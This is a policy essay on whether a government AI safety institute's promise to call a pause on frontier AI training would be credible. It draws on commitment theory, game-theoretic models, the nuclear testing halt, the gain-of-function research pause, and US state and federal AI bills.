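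A pause could fail in the same way. Suppose the government promises to hold every developer to a pause, but one company keeps training and releases a model that hospitals and the armed forces come to depend on. Shutting the model down would then do serious damage, so officials may settle for a fine. Other developers can foresee this, so each has a reason to keep training.

The background paper for the Nobel Prize (2004) that the two economists shared treats this as a problem of time consistency. In a version with two periods, the government sets policies p₁ and then p₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and W measures how well society does overall. A government that chooses p₂ when the second period arrives will pick the policy at which

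∂W/∂p₂ + (∂W/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) = 0

where X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which people respond to policy. The best plan made in advance has an extra term on the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂p₂) × [∂W/∂x₁ + (∂W/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

This term is the effect that expecting the later policy had on people's earlier decisions. By the second period those decisions are in the past, so the government has no reason to count the effect. In the flood plain example, it is the number of houses people would not have built if they had believed the government.

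A government also has its own reasons to avoid a pause call, which Kydland and Prescott left out by assuming that the government wants what the public wants. A pause call hurts the government politically right away, while much of the benefit goes to later governments and other countries.

They also pointed out that a change of administration affects expectations immediately. Developers could stop believing in a pause on election night, months before a new president did anything to the institute.

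Kydland and Prescott proposed that policymakers follow rules that are slow to change and simple enough for everyone to notice when they are broken. For example, Congress could legislate rules for taxes and the money supply that took effect only after two years. A similar delay could protect the conditions for a pause, as long as it applied to changing the conditions and not to calling the pause. But Kydland and Prescott would have allowed faster changes in emergencies, and any situation that justified a pause would probably count as one.

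### Tying the government's hands

In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. He paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) uses episodes like this to explain why the Crown found it hard to borrow.

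They described two ways for a ruler to make promises believable. He can build a record of keeping them, or he can accept constraints that prevent him from breaking them. They found that the first had very rarely worked, because sooner or later rulers needed money badly enough to break their word.

The second worked better after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government wanted so much money because it was at war with France. Earlier kings had wanted money too, but lenders had been much less willing to provide it.

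The settlement lasted partly because both sides gained from it. Parliament got new powers, and in return it gave William enough tax revenue to fight his war. Parliament had also shown that it could remove a king who ignored the rules.

A pause commitment has few of these supports. A president would not expect to lose office for blocking a call, and would get little in return for allowing one. The lenders of the 1690s also had allies in Parliament who could veto a change in the terms. Developers could not have a similar veto over the call itself, because they could use it to prevent any pause. But they would have something closer to the lenders' protection if they could sue when the government exempted a rival or continued the pause after the agreed conditions for ending it were met.

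### Why would politicians protect an agency from their successors?

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that the groups behind a new agency know they may soon lose power, so they try to protect the agency from whoever comes next. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on his chapter, lists several ways to do this. The groups can write detailed duties into law, staff the agency with professionals who will resist interference, and limit the number of political appointees. The groups can also put the agency in a safe part of the government and make it decide cases through court-like procedures.

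Biden's officials used some of these methods for the AI Safety Institute, whether or not they had successors in mind. They put it inside NIST and hired specialists, but no law protected its duties or its director.

If Moe is right, politicians who expect to lose the next election are the most willing to set up a well-protected pause institute. They can take credit for the promise, while the burden of keeping it falls on their opponents. A president who expects to stay in office has less reason to do this, since he would mainly be limiting his own choices. But a government about to lose power is often too weak to pass a law. Its opponents can also demand concessions, and Moe expected them to ask for an agency that politicians can easily influence and that does its job badly.

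Protection also makes an agency less effective. A law that allowed a pause call only above a certain amount of computing power would be hard for a new director to ignore, but developers might find dangerous ways to improve models without crossing that threshold. Court-like hearings would make it harder for the White House to suppress a call, but would also give a company's lawyers a way to delay one.

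### A simple model of the developer's choice

Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that the agreed conditions for a pause have been met, but the institute has not yet said anything. The developer can keep training, or it can stop now, relying on the promise that the institute will call a pause and the government will make every developer comply.

It gains B if it stops and its rivals stop too. It loses L if it stops alone, and it gets 0 if it carries on. If q is the chance of a call that holds everyone, the expected payoff from stopping is

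qB − (1 − q)L

This is at least zero, and the developer stops, when

q ≥ L / (B + L)

The chance q is the product of three others, q = s × v × e:

- **s** is the chance that the institute still has its mandate.
- **v** is the chance that, if it does, it is free to speak and makes the call.
- **e** is the chance that, if it makes the call, the government holds rivals to it.

Each chance is conditional on the one before, so it is correct to multiply them even if the same hostile president threatens all three.

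All the numbers that follow are invented. If B is 4 and L is 6, the developer stops when q is at least 6/10, or 0.6.

| | s | v | e | q | Expected payoff from stopping | Does it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive-created body | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.315 | −2.85 | No |
| Better protection only | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.441 | −1.59 | No |
| Better enforcement only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.504 | −0.96 | No |
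| Both | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.706 | +1.06 | Yes |

With these numbers, the developer stops only if both protection and enforcement improve. If enforcement stays at 0.5, q is too low even when the institute is certain to survive and speak, because it can't rise above 0.5. Stronger enforcement could in principle make up for weak protection, but e would have to be above 0.95.

Enforcement matters even more once the institute has called for a pause. The developer then knows that the institute kept its mandate and made the call, so only enforcement (e) is still uncertain. The developer carries on if e is 0.5 but stops if it is 0.8. Protecting the institute mainly affects what developers do before the call, such as whether they hold back a risky training run or spend money preparing for a pause.

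### Two changes of government

If s is 0.9 for one change of government and the risk is the same at the next, s over both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The executive-created body's q falls from 0.315 to about 0.284. For the body with better protection and better enforcement, s falls only from 0.98 to 0.96 and q from 0.706 to 0.691, and that q is still high enough for the developer to stop.

The value of 0.9 may be too high. Lewis's estimates imply that an average agency has about a 76 percent chance of merely existing after four years under an unfriendly president. Over two such terms the chance would be about 58 percent, so s could be at most 0.58. The developer would then carry on even if it was sure that a surviving institute would call for a pause and that the government would enforce it.

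How far ahead a developer has to look depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to start a training run next month may not need to think about the next election. But one deciding whether to spend ten years building data centers designed for easy inspection has to guess what several presidents will do.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a developer that carries on gets 0, even if the government enforces the pause. In practice it would probably be punished along with any rival that refused to stop. Suppose an enforced pause costs a company that ignores it 5. The developer now stops when

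q ≥ L / (B + L + 5) = 6/15 = 0.4

Better protection alone would then be enough, because it gives a q of 0.441. Penalties therefore help both by making rivals more likely to stop and by making it worse to continue.

An institute's warning may also depend on such penalties. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) draws on the theory of responsive regulation, in which regulators try mild measures first and harsher ones if those fail. The mild measures work only if companies believe the harsher ones will follow.

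The model also leaves out the developer's own interest in avoiding a disaster, which could lead it to stop at a lower q. But a company that stops alone may not make anyone much safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies racing through the period in which AI systems increasingly take over AI research. Three competing companies get through it in 18 months, but take 69 months when a common rule limits how much of their computing power goes to research. When only one company holds back, the race does not slow down, because the others still gain as much from speed. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, but they support the assumption that a developer loses a lot and achieves little by stopping alone.

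Foreign companies are also left out, since the US government can't by itself hold a Chinese developer to a pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that almost any lasting restraint requires countries to verify what others are doing, because a country that slows down alone risks falling behind.

A short pause may still be acceptable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country six months behind the leader that gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas spreading from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. A developer might accept a three-month pause on those terms but reject a two-year one.

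Finally, the institute could be wrong. If its tests produced a false alarm, developers would lose months of work and would probably trust the next call less. A developer therefore has to judge the institute's competence as well as its freedom to speak.

### Ending a pause on the promised terms

A president who can redirect an institute can also tell it to end a pause too soon or keep one in place too long. If he ends a pause early for everyone, the companies that stopped don't fall behind, but the public loses the protection and the institute looks unreliable. If he ends it early only for a company he favors, the others fall behind that company while they remain paused.

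A government can be just as tempted to let a pause go on too long. Companies with the best models may lobby to extend it because it keeps challengers behind them.

Kydland and Prescott's second example, patents, has the same structure. Once someone has invented a drug, society would be better off if everyone could copy it, but a government that cancelled the patent would discourage future inventors. Likewise, once developers have stopped, keeping them stopped might look like the safest choice. But if developers expect this, they are less likely to stop.

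The simple model can show how much this matters. Suppose developers think there is an 80 percent chance that a pause will end as promised, and that a pause that drags on costs them 4. The expected gain from stopping together falls from 4 to

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4

The threshold then rises from 0.6 to 6/8.4, or about 0.714. The institute with good protection and good enforcement has a q of 0.706, which is now too low, so the developer would no longer stop. A fairly small doubt about the end of the pause is enough to undo the improvements at the start.

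Legislators could decide whether a pause ends or continues by default. If it lapses unless the institute renews it, officials cannot prolong it just by ignoring requests to lift it, but a president who wants to end it early only has to stop the institute from publishing a renewal. If it continues until the institute withdraws it, the president can prolong it by doing nothing. The White House has reportedly already kept the institute from publishing, so automatic expiry would probably make American pauses too short more often than too long.

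A long pause is also hard to sustain for technical reasons. In Gan's model of two countries, computing power doubles every six months even while both have paused, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can catch up. The follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's level if it resumes at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it resumes after two years. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so both need more expensive monitoring to deter cheating.

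In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the two countries can't sustain one. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends the original limit to 25.5 months. The numbers depend on assumptions about how much each country values the agreement, but they suggest that a promise to pause for five years is harder to believe than one to pause for a year and then review the evidence.

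Growth in computing power also affects how fast development resumes after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that a developer uses its chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. During a pause, it can keep serving customers, doing safety research and buying chips. If research capacity doubles every year, as Gan assumes, a company that returned to full speed after a one-year pause would advance about twice as fast as it would have at the same level of capability a year earlier. The terms for ending a pause may need to limit how quickly developers can speed up again.

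Exit terms can also make a pause easier to accept. A developer would lose less by stopping alone if it could restart as soon as the government failed to make a rival comply with the call. If this cut L from 6 to 3, the threshold would fall to 3/7, or about 0.43, and either better protection or better enforcement would be enough. This works only if the developer can find out quickly that a rival is cheating.

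### Can reputation or shared interest replace law?

Many promises are kept without a law to enforce them. A government that wants developers to keep submitting their models for testing has a reason to treat those developers fairly, and an institute can earn trust by publishing accurate results for years. Informal commitments work best when the parties deal with each other often, can see who broke a promise, and care about their future dealings.

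A pause call is a much harder test of a reputation because it may happen only once, and at a time when breaking the promise seems more valuable than anything the government could gain from being trusted later. North and Weingast noted that kings who usually repaid their debts were likely to default during major wars, when they feared for their survival. They thought legal constraints should support a reputation at those times, not replace it. A president who believed a pause would let China win an AI race would be in a similar position.

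Developers may be able to restrain one another without the government's help if they all fear the same disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can develop AI at any speed from 0 (a full stop) to a maximum of 1. Safety research improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

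In their model, a company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. A single number, the effective hazard, sums up how dangerous it is to race starting from the safe limit. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research allows. There are three possible situations:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
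- If it is between that level and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can be stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, and racing at all times is not.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, in the middle range. Both companies would prefer pacing to racing, but a leader does slightly worse by slowing down if its rival never does. It gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Both companies keep pacing because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too.

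An institute could be useful in this middle range even without legal powers. Each company would be willing to slow down if it expected the other to do the same, and a public call might create that expectation in both at once. The institute would need to be free to speak and respected by both companies.

Secrecy makes this harder because companies often use new models internally before anyone outside knows about them, so one could build up a lead before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the hazard is in the middle range, pacing can survive only if the delay before a rival notices is short enough. If the hazard is high enough, pacing survives however long the delay is. An institute with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay, but only if it could tell a company's rivals what it had found.

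The model has only two companies and assumes they agree on how dangerous AI is. Real developers disagree, sometimes sharply, and a company that thinks the danger is low will race even if its rivals think it is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries choosing between racing toward superintelligence and pausing. Whether a pause is in a country's own interest again depends partly on how much harm losing control would cause and how large the winner's advantage would be.

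Companies' policies suggest that shared interest has not been enough so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their commitments to halt development if safety measures proved inadequate. Eight scored 25 percent or less. The other four tied for the highest score, 50 percent. They included Anthropic, which had committed to pausing the training of more capable models.

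In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy reflects what a developer loses by pausing alone. Developers will sometimes accept a short delay alone, as Anthropic did that November when it held back its latest model for six weeks, but Anthropic chose the length of that delay itself.

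Shared interest may instead lead companies to ask for a law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) shows in a model of AI development that companies can prefer regulation to none, and even be willing to pay for it, because it guarantees that the others will keep their side of an agreement. But weak regulation can leave both the technology and the companies worse off. A pause rule that bound only the companies already willing to stop would carry a similar risk, because it would help the companies that were unwilling.

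## Can a pause hold across governments without a statute?

The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since September 1992, although no statute has banned underground tests since 1998. A pause can therefore last through several changes of government without a law requiring it. But after federal officials paused funding for some virus research in 2014, the policy on that research has changed under every president since. The nuclear halt had practical supports that the virus pause lacked, and a halt in AI training would lack most of them too.

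### A halt that outlived the law behind it

Congress began the halt in nuclear testing over the objections of President George H. W. Bush's defense secretary, Dick Cheney. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported in July that Cheney disputed the argument that stopping tests would discourage countries such as Iraq and North Korea from seeking nuclear weapons. But 52 senators had already sponsored a test ban, and on 3 August the Senate voted for one by 68 to 26. Bush later signed it into law as part of a spending bill.

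The ban came in stages, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. Testing would stop for nine months. For the next three and a quarter years the government could carry out up to 15 tests, but only to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons. All underground testing would end after 30 September 1996. Congress enforced these limits by barring federal spending on any test the amendment did not permit, according to the text in the Congressional Record.

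The law also provided that the ban would lift if a foreign country tested a nuclear weapon after September 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998, so on that wording the statutory ban ended less than two years after it took full effect.

In 1996 Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, but in October 1999 senators voted against it by 51 to 48. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) argues that countries that have signed the treaty must still not defeat its purpose, even though it has never come into force. That obligation is fairly weak, because a president could end it by announcing that the United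 States no longer intended to ratify the treaty.

Presidents of both parties kept the halt on nuclear testing anyway. Trump restated it in his 2018 review of nuclear policy, and Biden did the same in 2022. The government never carried out any of the 15 tests Congress had allowed.

A statute did start this pause, even if it didn't sustain it. Bush's administration would probably have kept testing if Congress had let it. The law may have mattered most in its first few years, when it gave the weapons laboratories a strong reason to find other ways of checking their weapons. By the time the ban lapsed, they had a well-funded program for doing so. A temporary law can have a lasting effect if people use the time to make the banned activity less necessary.

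### What happened after Trump said testing would resume?

On 30 October 2025 Trump told reporters that it was "appropriate" for the United States to test nuclear weapons again because other countries were doing so, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would be "noncritical explosions", according to Madhani's *Trump’s nuclear weapons tests will involve ‘noncritical explosions,’ not atomic blasts* (2025). Between the start of the testing moratorium and May 2024, the United States had already carried out 34 such experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

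But officials left the question open. In December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what policy change, if any, would follow. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing program would look like, and he did not rule out underground nuclear explosions (Newsmax, *State Dept*, 2026). His colleague Christopher Yeaw has defended preparations to resume explosive tests on an "equal basis" with other countries, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

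On 30 September 2026 the US government set off an underground explosion in Nevada, using chemical rather than nuclear explosives. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, wanted to get better at detecting small nuclear tests (NNSA (2026)).

The halt has so far survived a president who said he would end it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States plans on needing 24 to 36 months to prepare a nuclear test. Even if Trump had made a firm decision on the day he spoke, the first explosion would come between October 2027 and October 2028, so there was no reason to expect one by the autumn of 2026.

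The delay protects the halt because a president who wants to test must keep wanting to for two or three years, while opponents organize and Congress decides whether to pay. A 2012 National Academies study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that environmental, health and safety rules account for more of the delay than technical preparation does. A president can waive those rules by declaring a national emergency, so the protection is not absolute. An AI pause would have no comparable delay.

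### The virus pause ran for three years instead of one

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a pathogen to learn how it might evolve, for example by making it spread more easily. The work became controversial in 2012, after two groups made the bird flu virus H5N1 able to spread between ferrets through the air. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes the year-long moratorium on H5N1 research that followed.

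On 17 October 2014 the Obama administration announced a broader pause. It would release no new federal money for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. The administration did not need a new law because it could withhold grants.

The announcement had two large gaps. The government could only encourage scientists who already had grants or private money to stop (U.S. Government, 2014). The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later said that the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments during the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

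The administration said in advance how the pause would end. An advisory board would weigh the risks and benefits, the National Academies would hold a conference, and the government would then adopt a new policy and declare the pause over. Officials expected this to take less than a year, but it took 38 months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) announced the end of the pause on 19 December 2017, the day the health department adopted a system for reviewing risky projects individually before funding them.

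Trump was president by then, but the new reviews followed guidance that Obama's administration had issued on 9 January 2017, eleven days before it left office. The pause therefore survived the change of president by eleven months and ended in the way Obama's officials had laid down. A developer wondering how an AI pause would end could take some comfort from this, but should not rely on the official timetable.

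Later policy was less stable. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued new rules for risky biological research, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes how Trump ordered officials on 5 May to revise or replace the rules, although research institutions had already prepared to comply. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also called for agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready. Two days later NIH announced that it would stop accepting applications for such work.

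Trump gave his officials 120 days to write the replacement policy. It is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline projects to an independent review, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the government planned to put it into effect in mid-November.

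Biden and Trump both wanted to restrict this research, Trump more tightly. He still threw out Biden's rules the day before they were due to take effect. An AI developer would face the same risk even if the next president supported a pause, because the new administration might want different thresholds or a different agency in charge. A company that had spent a year preparing for one set of terms would have to start again.

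Both presidents also relied mainly on federal funding to control the research. No general federal law covers laboratory safety, and most privately funded work falls outside the government's policies. In his 2025 order, Trump asked for a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's authority over research it doesn't fund. The 2026 policy leaves privately funded research to a working group, which will explore what more the government could do.

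### Why did the nuclear halt last?

A nuclear explosion is hard to hide. The treaty's monitoring network has more than 300 stations and laboratories in over 90 countries, and can detect a blast equal to 500 tons of TNT, about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd (2026), who heads the organization that runs the network, writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that it picked up every test North Korea has declared. No comparable network can detect an experiment in a virus laboratory, so funding agencies depend on scientists and their universities to report their work.

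The halt on nuclear testing is under most strain over very small tests, which are the hardest to detect. American officials accuse Russia and China of secretly carrying out such tests, which both countries deny. DiNanno told senators that this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because full on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty comes into force. A suspicion that nobody can disprove may damage a pause as much as a proven violation.

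AI training, like a very small nuclear test, is hard to detect from outside. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a big data center, but an outsider would find it much harder to tell whether its chips were training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors inside the building could learn more if companies and governments agreed to let them in.

The weapons laboratories also had an alternative to explosive tests. Since 1993 they have used computer simulations and experiments without a nuclear yield to check that the weapons still work. In August 2024 the head of the NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" to resume explosive tests. Virologists did not have as good a substitute. In 2014 the government asked its advisers to compare gain-of-function work with safer methods, but CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some scientists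 were still waiting to resume their experiments when the pause ended.

During a pause, AI developers could work on safety research, smaller models or better products built from existing models, but these are only partial substitutes for large training runs. The weapons laboratories mainly wanted to know that existing weapons were reliable, which they could find out without a test. AI developers want more capable models, and large training runs are one of the main ways to get them. A pause would probably hold better if it covered one dangerous kind of training and left companies another route to a useful product.

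Rivals' own halts also helped. The Soviet Union and France had announced theirs before Congress acted, and Russia continued the Soviet one, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021). Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). American presidents did not resume testing after India, Pakistan and North Korea tested, though the 1992 law would have allowed it.

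The United States was probably able to refrain from nuclear testing because it was ahead. It had carried out 1,054 tests and had better simulations than anyone else. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that if the United States started testing again, Russia and China could do the same and catch up. A halt therefore preserves an American advantage. The leading AI company might like a pause for the same reason, but the companies trailing it would have less incentive to accept one, and its lead might be only a few months.

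The two halts also differed in what they offered their likely opponents. The weapons laboratories received a research program to replace the tests, and for fiscal year 2026 the NNSA requested $4.2 billion for the research account that supports much of it. Virologists lost grants and received little in return. Their professional society, ASM, now says the 2026 policy will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats".

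AI companies are much richer than university virology departments, and several have direct access to the president. The nuclear example suggests giving them something valuable, such as government contracts for safety research, in exchange for stopping. This would be expensive, and voters might object to paying companies not to do something dangerous. It could still be cheaper than fighting them in court and in Congress.

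Financial pressure pushed the nuclear powers toward a halt in testing. Russia's economy was so weak in 1992 that the country could hardly afford to test, which was one reason Boris Yeltsin wanted a moratorium. A pause in AI training would save some electricity, but companies have already spent enormous sums on chips, and their investors expect a return.

If AI training were halted, developers would therefore have partial substitutes for it, and the leading company might want to freeze the race. But reliable detection, restraint by most rivals and a favorable balance of interests would not exist unless governments created them. The nuclear powers had some of these advantages before their halt and created others during it, so the lack of them today does not mean an AI pause must fail. Still, the fact that the nuclear halt lasted thirty years is not enough reason to expect an AI pause to last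 as long.

### Supports an institute could use now

An AI institute without a federal statute could still look for support elsewhere. The table compares five possibilities.

| Support | Who could enforce it? | Would it survive a change of government? | Could it carry a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers published in advance | Nobody, though critics could point to a broken promise | Only if new officials kept them | No, but they could make a pause call harder to avoid |
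| Contracts with developers | The agency that signed them, and the Justice Department | On paper, but new officials could waive or end them | Only at companies that need federal business |
| Companies' own safety policies | The company's board, and California's attorney general in some cases | Yes, but the company could rewrite them | A short one, at one company |
| Outside evaluators | Nobody | Yes, if companies kept giving them access | No, but they could publish a warning |
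| State laws | State officials, through the courts | Yes, unless Congress overrode them | Not the current ones |

The institute could publish the test results that would lead it to call a pause, such as a model breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help in more than half of its attempts. A developer could not sue the institute for ignoring this threshold. But a director who wanted to ignore it would have to explain why, and one who deleted it would probably attract attention.

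The nuclear and virus cases suggest how to write such triggers. The 1992 law lifted the ban when another country tested a weapon, which scientists around the world could confirm. The 2014 virus pause lasted until officials adopted a policy, so they could prolong it by working slowly. A good trigger for an AI pause would be more like the 1992 one. Several organizations would need to be able to run the same test, because a published threshold is of little use if the White House can keep the only result secret.

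### Contracts and the government's buying power

The institute's 2024 agreements with developers impose no binding duty to stop, but the government could write stricter contracts. Trump's 2025 order on virus research offers a model. It told agencies to include in every life-science grant and contract a term that makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. A university that falsely certifies compliance could be sued under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. It could also lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility for new grants.

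An agency that buys AI services could likewise require the seller to stop certain kinds of training after a pause call. The contract would still exist after an election, but the new administration could choose not to enforce it or leave the term out of the next contract. If the seller's rivals had not agreed to the same term, only the seller would have to stop.

The threat would probably deter an AI company less than a university. Many virology laboratories could not easily survive without federal grants, while a frontier developer with a large private business might give up its government contracts to keep training. Developers could instead sign contracts with one another, which a president could not waive. But competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so they would need legal advice and perhaps an exemption before signing.

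### Companies revise their promises too

A company's own safety policy does not depend on who wins an election, but its leaders can change it, often faster than a government can change a regulation. The clearest case is Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, which originally applied regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026, Anthropic made the promise depend on having a significant lead over competitors.

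Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. If others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would find it harder to do useful safety research. The argument is reasonable and fits the earlier model of a developer that loses a lot by stopping alone. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the original promise. By 2026 competition was more intense, and the company would have lost more by keeping the promise.

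The new condition also makes the promise least useful when a pause may be most needed. If three frontier companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so this kind of policy would not require any of them to stop.

### Evaluators whom the president cannot dismiss

Nonprofit groups such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help, test models from several companies. The president cannot dismiss their directors or move their staff to the White House. These groups could therefore publish a warning that a government institute had to withhold.

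But companies control these evaluators' access, even under the voluntary White House accord, and can make them sign confidentiality agreements. An evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it tests may also hesitate to publish something that would lose it future work.

Government and private testers have different weaknesses, so each could make up for some of the other's. If the White House stopped the institute from publishing, an outside group that had run the same tests could still report the result. If a company shut out the outside group, the institute might still have access. Neither arrangement would work if the company refused to cooperate with both testers. Outside groups could reduce this risk by insisting, before they start work, on the right to publish whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold, without the technical details.

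### State laws, and whether Congress will override them

State attorneys general do not report to the president, so he cannot order them to drop a case. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own plan.

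This could give some legal force to a company's promise to pause. If a developer's plan said it would stop training when a model reached a certain capability, and it kept training anyway, California could sue. But companies don't have to include such a promise, and they can change their plans as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. A $1 million penalty is also very small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

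New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois lawmakers have taken up frontier AI safety too. Neither the California nor the New York law creates an official who can halt training across the industry. A state could try to create one, but a company might move its training runs to another state, and would probably argue in court that one state cannot regulate AI development for the whole country.

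Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but as of early December 2026 it had not done so for frontier AI. In June, a bipartisan group in the House proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). A three-year override could suspend a state pause law through a presidential election, and developers would have to guess whether Congress would renew the override.

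Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that by late November Representative Lori Trahan, a leading Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with the Republican Jay Obernolte, to make its override of state laws much narrower. The new version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, so states could keep stronger rules or add new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

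The midterm elections make a broad federal override of state laws less likely, since Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. For the next two years, the federal government will probably be less likely to undo state laws than the promises on the institute's website. But for state law to support a pause, a legislature would first have to pass a law that requires companies to stop.

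## Would a statute make the institute's commitments credible?

A statute would make the US institute harder to abolish, but that alone would not make a commitment to pause credible. Congress had four main proposals in 2026 to write government AI testing into law. None is known to require government testers to publish a worrying result, and none would give anyone direct power to stop a training run. A fifth bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development in an emergency.

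### What the four proposals contain

The U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, in effect giving the institute a fourth name. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced a bill with a similar aim, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), in February 2026.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan went further in June with a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would also place duties on AI companies. The newest proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, it would make reviews by the National Security Agency (NSA) compulsory before a company releases a model.

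| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Center inside NIST, for five years | Center inside NIST, with no end date | Center under the commerce secretary, for three years | Gives reviews to an existing agency, the NSA |
| Director | Commerce secretary appoints; no fixed term | No separate director; the head of NIST is in charge | Commerce secretary appoints; no fixed term | President appoints the head of the NSA |
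| Money | Authorizes $20 million a year | No sum of its own | Authorizes $100 million a year, plus fees | No sum announced |
| Publishing results | Director may publish | Head of NIST may release combined, anonymous data | Director must publish summaries of audits, but not test results | No duty announced |
| Power over developers | None | None | Compulsory outside audits, fines and court orders | Can hold up a release |

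Congress would still have to appropriate the sums in the table. The draft would partly avoid this problem by letting its center charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licenses, and spend the money without waiting for a yearly appropriation.

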